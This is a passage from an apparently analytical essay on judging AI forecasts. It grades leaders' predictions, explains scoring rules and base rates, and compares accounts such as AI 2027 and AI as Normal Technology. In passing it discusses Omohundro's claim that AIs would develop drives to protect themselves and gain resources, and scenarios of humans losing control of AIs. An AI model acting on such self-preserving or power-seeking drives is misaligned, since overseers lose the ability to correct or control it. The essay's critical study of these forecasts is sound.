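| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

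These forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected much faster AI progress than LEAP's panel did. Yet even they underestimated revenue by almost half, perhaps partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculated that a typical forecast would still have been far too low with a current figure.

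### Company leaders' predictions

Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some of the leaders' most prominent predictions with specific dates failed, although Todd's results might suggest that the leaders were the better guides.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had settled five of its 11 entries by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

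- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The site is a weak authority because it chooses the "loudest" predictions, and five results can't establish anyone's success rate. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade, because programmers were using coding agents at work in 2025 while most other workers were not. Musk's prediction is the clearest failure, since AI in 2025 still did worse than people at many ordinary tasks.

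Todd and the Ledger can both be right about company leaders because they measure different things. The Ledger counts a prediction as correct only if the event happened by the stated date, so one that comes true six months late is a miss. Todd measures how late it was, and would count the same prediction as nearly right. Hassabis missed his deadline for Navier–Stokes by about two months, and a different company solved it than he had predicted. But he was much closer than the AI Impacts respondents who expected to wait until the 2050s, and an error of two months matters far less for planning than one of 25 years.

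The Ledger's fourth miss shows how a forecast about technology can differ from one about its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. But the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This increase refutes his career advice, but it doesn't measure how well AI can read a scan, since hospitals may need radiologists for other reasons.

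### Do these records tell us who is right about an intelligence explosion?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link in the 2022 tournament between how well participants predicted test scores and their views of the long-run future. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the most accurate did not consistently see more or less danger from AI, or from any other threat, than the least accurate. If the most accurate forecasters had shared a view of the long-run future, their record would have been a reason to trust it.

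Epoch AI similarly found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. This makes sense, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is still decades away, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are less informative about progress towards it than Eli Lifland does.

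The recent misses are a good reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores, at least those below the current trend, but a weaker reason to expect faster economic growth. Although AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted, $100 billion a year is small compared with the US economy, and forecasters who expected little change in GDP have been right so far.

They are even weaker evidence about takeoff. Scores can rise quickly because companies spend more on computing power, and a rise of that kind isn't evidence about whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement on a fixed supply of chips. Someone could have underestimated AI's scores on every test since 2021 and still be right that r is below 1.

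*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, partly to find out which early signs predict later progress. Some longer forecasts can also be checked soon. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, both groups will have badly underestimated AI again, but that won't show how fast the takeoff will be.

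## How do researchers tell a well-founded forecast from a speculative story?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an intelligence explosion against events, so researchers have to judge it by how its authors made it. Published work on forecasting mostly agrees that the claim should be clear enough to turn out false, that the author should spread probability over dates, and that other people should be able to test the assumptions one at a time. None of the popular accounts meets all three criteria. Critics have found many faults in *AI 2027*, partly because it is the easiest to check.

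### Claims that can turn out false

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues published a scheme for analysing AI predictions. They first identify the type of prediction, which may be a date for a milestone, a description of what would follow if certain conditions held, a plan that would work, or a general statement about the field, such as that AI needs a new theory of knowledge. They then identify what supports the prediction, which could be a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert.

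Researchers next look for the part of the forecast that could be false. Steve Omohundro, for example, had argued that AIs built for almost any purpose, even playing chess, would develop drives to protect themselves and gain resources. Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that such drives could emerge, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain but thought the strong one needed extra assumptions, since many people show no great desire for power or self-improvement, and Omohundro had not shown why AIs would differ from them. A reader who misses the distinction may take an argument that these drives could emerge as proof that they will.

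In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found few, partly because so many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was much easier to judge because anyone could compare it with a measurement. Similarly, "AGI by 2029" is hard to judge without a definition of AGI. LEAP's definition specifies a level of skill, a share of tasks and a maximum cost.

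*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter check, the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. Even specialists find it difficult to write such questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked forecasters which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and his team later had to check whether the results changed if India counted as a nuclear power before its 1998 tests.

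### Probabilities and scores

A clear question still needs a probability before anyone can score the answer. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030, another gives it 30%, and it does not arrive. The first scores 0.64 and the second 0.09, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

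Tetlock and colleagues also use a logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more severely. The same two forecasters would score 1.61 and 0.36, and anyone who had been 100% certain of the wrong outcome would receive an infinite penalty. Elon Musk will receive that penalty if AI does not exceed all humans combined by 2030. Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability.

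A forecaster's score also needs a baseline, because a forecaster can score well by answering only easy questions. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that world population will be above five billion in ten years. He recommends comparing forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the trend, but found that this wasn't possible for most old studies. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

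Tetlock's team compared specialists with other forecasters by scoring forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also easily beat a forecast of no change over the two longer periods. On changes to national borders, however, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092).

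Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, and expertise sometimes helps. But these were small groups, and Tetlock's team chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes. An intelligence explosion would be fast and unprecedented, so the success with nuclear weapons is little reason to trust anyone's forecast of one.

### Assumptions, models and comparisons

Forecasts that extend a past trend often rely on unstated assumptions. To find them, Armstrong and colleagues imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would have survived. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, used the dates of earlier revolutions, including farming and industry, to predict when the next one would come. If Europe had had less coal, the industrial revolution might have started much later, and Hanson's method would have given a different date. Moore's law, the regular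 growth in the number of transistors on a chip, holds up better under this test, because it is hard to imagine a modern technological economy in which computing did not improve at a similar rate.

A model should also match past data, and reasonable changes to its inputs should not greatly alter its results. The model behind *AI 2027* did not match past data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model is sensitive to its inputs. It estimates when AI developers will have as much computing power as the human brain, by one of several measures, and it gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades. Analysts who put newer trends into models of this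 kind got dates around 2030. Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion presents such uncertainty better, because it varied every input and showed which one mattered most.

Forecasts based on the trends with the best record tend to be the most modest. "Scaling laws" relate a language model's error at predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it, and they have held over several orders of magnitude. But they don't show what error rate would allow AI to do research, so forecasters have to rely on judgement for that step.

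Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which needs only hard work and resources, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. As an example of insight, the researchers gave the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for well over a century, and they doubted that anyone could predict when a proof would come. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, more than twenty years before the date that AI Impacts' respondents had forecast for a problem of this kind. So if AGI depends on insight, it could come much earlier or much later than expected, and a narrow range of dates would be hard to justify.

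When a forecaster has no good model, the usual advice is to start from how often similar things have happened. That rate depends on which things count as similar. In 1997 Tetlock listed 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, and by 2022 two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, had become declared nuclear powers, a rate of about 10%. If he had included all of the world's 200 or so countries, the rate would have been below 2%, even with India added to the new nuclear powers. The shorter list is more suitable because it leaves out countries, such as Iceland, for which nobody needed a forecast.

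Nobody knows which comparisons are right for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried several ways of choosing and combining them. The resulting starting estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the comparisons did not support odds above 50%, which is evidence against near-certain doom, but the range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any other opinion. When an author offers only one comparison, that choice probably matters more than any later step in the argument.

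### Warning signs, interests and outside review

A forecaster should be able to name something that would change their mind before the final outcome is known. RAND's review suggests two signs that would undermine forecasts of a distant AGI: AI that completes several-week software projects by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares name much less that would change their minds. They don't accept success with weaker AIs as a real test, so even decades of safe AI would hardly count against their prediction. They may be right, but this makes their prediction very hard to test in time.

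Developers watch for "precursor" abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that nobody can ensure they will appear first. A sudden breakthrough might skip them. Finding a precursor is therefore stronger evidence of danger than not finding one is of safety.

Readers also need to know who benefits from a forecast or from the data behind it. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. METR was more open about its own conflicts of interest when it assessed Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the result false.

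Outside reviewers can rate a forecaster's record much lower than the forecaster does. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, allowing two extra years for them to come true. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific predictions. Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady growth in computing deserved more trust than his assessment of his own accuracy.

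Few forecasts of AGI get this much scrutiny. RAND's review found that researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or look for errors in their code. The examination of *AI 2027* by titotal, a pseudonymous volunteer, is a valuable exception.

### How likely is a detailed story?

Adding a detail to a story can make it more vivid but never more probable. If a scenario needs six independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is

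0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. Someone who finds every step convincing should therefore still expect the story as a whole to be wrong. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11%.

This calculation is easy to misuse, because the steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case all six steps are certain, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 60% chance. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all six is now

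0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.52

which is twice as high. To avoid the mistake, a forecaster can estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. In this example the second step would then have an 85% chance instead of 80%, because the success of the first is evidence that research is easy to automate. Multiplying those figures gives the right answer whether or not the steps are related.

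Several routes may also lead to the same result. If three independent routes to superintelligence each have a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Small risks add up over time in the same way. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which gives a 63.4% chance of at least one war in a century if the years are independent.

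A critic can make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, and an enthusiast can make it look likely by listing more routes to it. It helps to ask which steps the conclusion needs. *AI 2027* gives a low probability to the particular goals its AIs have, but people could also lose control of AIs with many other goals. The story does need AI to greatly speed up AI research, so doubts about that step weaken the whole forecast.

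The probabilities of the steps may themselves be very uncertain. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages then mislead, and concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is more likely than not to be below 3%. If two theories are equally credible, and the risk is 0.1% under one and 20% under the other, the average is about 10%, even though there is an even chance that the risk is only 0.1%. Bates is right that giving only the average hides this disagreement. But someone who has to decide on precautions before learning which theory is true should still use the average.

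Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. In scenario planning, as *Polyscene* (2026) describes it, analysts write several credible futures and an organisation prepares for each, without trying to forecast which will occur. One planning group's scenarios ranged from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. Military planners likewise prepare for wars they consider unlikely. RAND's review recommends using AGI forecasts in this way, and suggests planning for the harder cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

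Writing a scenario also forces forecasters to specify details that a general argument can leave open. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to decide how much AI would speed up research at each stage of their story, and Steve Newman used Amdahl's law to challenge those figures. It would have been much harder for him to challenge a prediction that progress would simply "accelerate".

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a story "is neither a prediction nor evidence for some particular future". For example, Kurzweil's 1999 book includes conversations with an imaginary woman from the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues drew from her experiences a claim that others can dispute, that people and AIs would get along socially over the long term, but did not treat the experiences themselves as evidence.

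*AI 2027* is harder to classify. It has two endings, like a planning exercise, but superhuman AI arrives in 2027 in both, and a proper set of scenarios would include a future in which it doesn't. *AI 2027* also presents its story as a best guess at the most likely course of events and supports it with dated forecasts, so calling it only a scenario isn't a fair answer to criticism of those dates.

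### Four accounts compared

The table applies the main criteria to three popular accounts and to the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

| Criterion | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the claim fail? | Yes, it names a job and a year | Yes, on many points | Partly, since "normal" is elastic | Yes, though "every task" is hard to check |
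| Probabilities over dates | No | Yes, in the supporting forecasts | No, only "decades" | Yes |
| Assumptions stated separately | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Few, since respondents mainly gave numbers |
| Model tested | No, it extends trends | Yes, and it fitted the past badly | No, it relies on history | No model |
| Main comparison | Recent AI progress | Recent AI progress | Electricity and the internet | Each respondent's own |
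| Outside review | Informal | Detailed, including the code | Detailed, by its rivals | Academic journal |

*AI 2027* does well in most rows, which means readers can find its mistakes, but it may still contain many. The survey gives the fullest probabilities but the least reasoning, so readers can't tell whether its respondents had excellent reasons for their dates or none. Grace and colleagues recommend combining the survey's forecasts with other evidence, including hardware trends and economic analysis. Aschenbrenner explained his reasoning much more fully than the survey's respondents could, but readers can't tell how surprised he would be if 2027 passed without an automated AI researcher.

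Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* should face the same questions as the other two accounts, though it is often questioned less because its conclusion is less dramatic. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises their view, it is normal for a new technology to cause bubbles, monopolies, job losses, a dangerous early period and an arms race between attack and defence. If all of these fit the account, then seeing them happen doesn't support it over its rivals. The account can be tested on its more specific predictions about human control, the decades that change will take, and AI's limits at persuasion and forecasting.

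Its central comparison also assumes part of what it needs to prove. Electricity spread slowly, but it could not do research to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this objection, arguing that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself and so overturn any calculation about what it can't do. That reply depends on a prediction just as disputed as the one it attacks. Still, choosing between the two accounts requires knowing whether automated research makes AI different from earlier technologies, and researchers can't determine that by listing earlier technologies.

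Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. This is a real test with a deadline, though people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose". He and Kapoor also have a stake in their thesis, since they are expanding it into a book for publication in 2027, as they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The *AI 2027* team has a stake in its forecast too, because it wants governments to slow AI development, and an early date makes that request more urgent.

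### What the criteria cannot do

These criteria would have misled a careful reader in 1965. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and several had built computers or programs. They divided the problem into parts and pointed to earlier successes, but their forecast was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, and his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI* ridiculed the field. Yet he correctly predicted that the early optimism would fade and that the ambiguity of language would cause great trouble, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits. After examining both cases, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that their own tools "provide only weak evidence".

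The Dartmouth plan failed because it assumed that computers would soon handle things any child can do, such as understanding a sentence. This seemed reasonable because computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people could manage, and nobody yet knew that the childlike tasks were far harder for a machine. A forecast that predicts an intelligence explosion, or one that rules it out, could contain a similar mistake, and better arithmetic would not reveal it.

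An event that has never happened also has no base rate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes between being unable to assign probabilities to a list of possible events, a kind of uncertainty the economist Frank Knight described, and being unable to list the events, which may be the case with advanced AI.

For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on the risk of extinction makes speculation look precise. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by someone who disclosed working for Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Forecasters can be tracked this way on next year's test scores, but nobody will build up a record on extinction. A better argument for numbers is that judgements made without them usually involve guesswork too. Narayanan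 and Kapoor themselves consider a secret intelligence explosion much less likely than their rivals do, which is also a judgement of probability, but a vaguer one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise: a single probability can be informative if its author specifies the period, the assumptions, the evidence and the exact outcome. A bare "P(doom)" of 10% meets none of these conditions, whereas LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe meet most of them, because they specify a death toll and a date and assume either slow or rapid progress.

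A vague forecast can still be useful. In 1964 someone predicted that a central store of data with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people, so nobody can score it. But a library or newspaper that took the forecast seriously would have been better prepared for the internet than one that dismissed it as too vague.

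A forecast can change the future it describes. Gordon Moore said his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies planned their research around it. A warning can instead delay or prevent what it predicts. If governments slow AI development because they believe *AI 2027*, and superhuman AI then arrives in the 2030s, the date alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown caused the delay.
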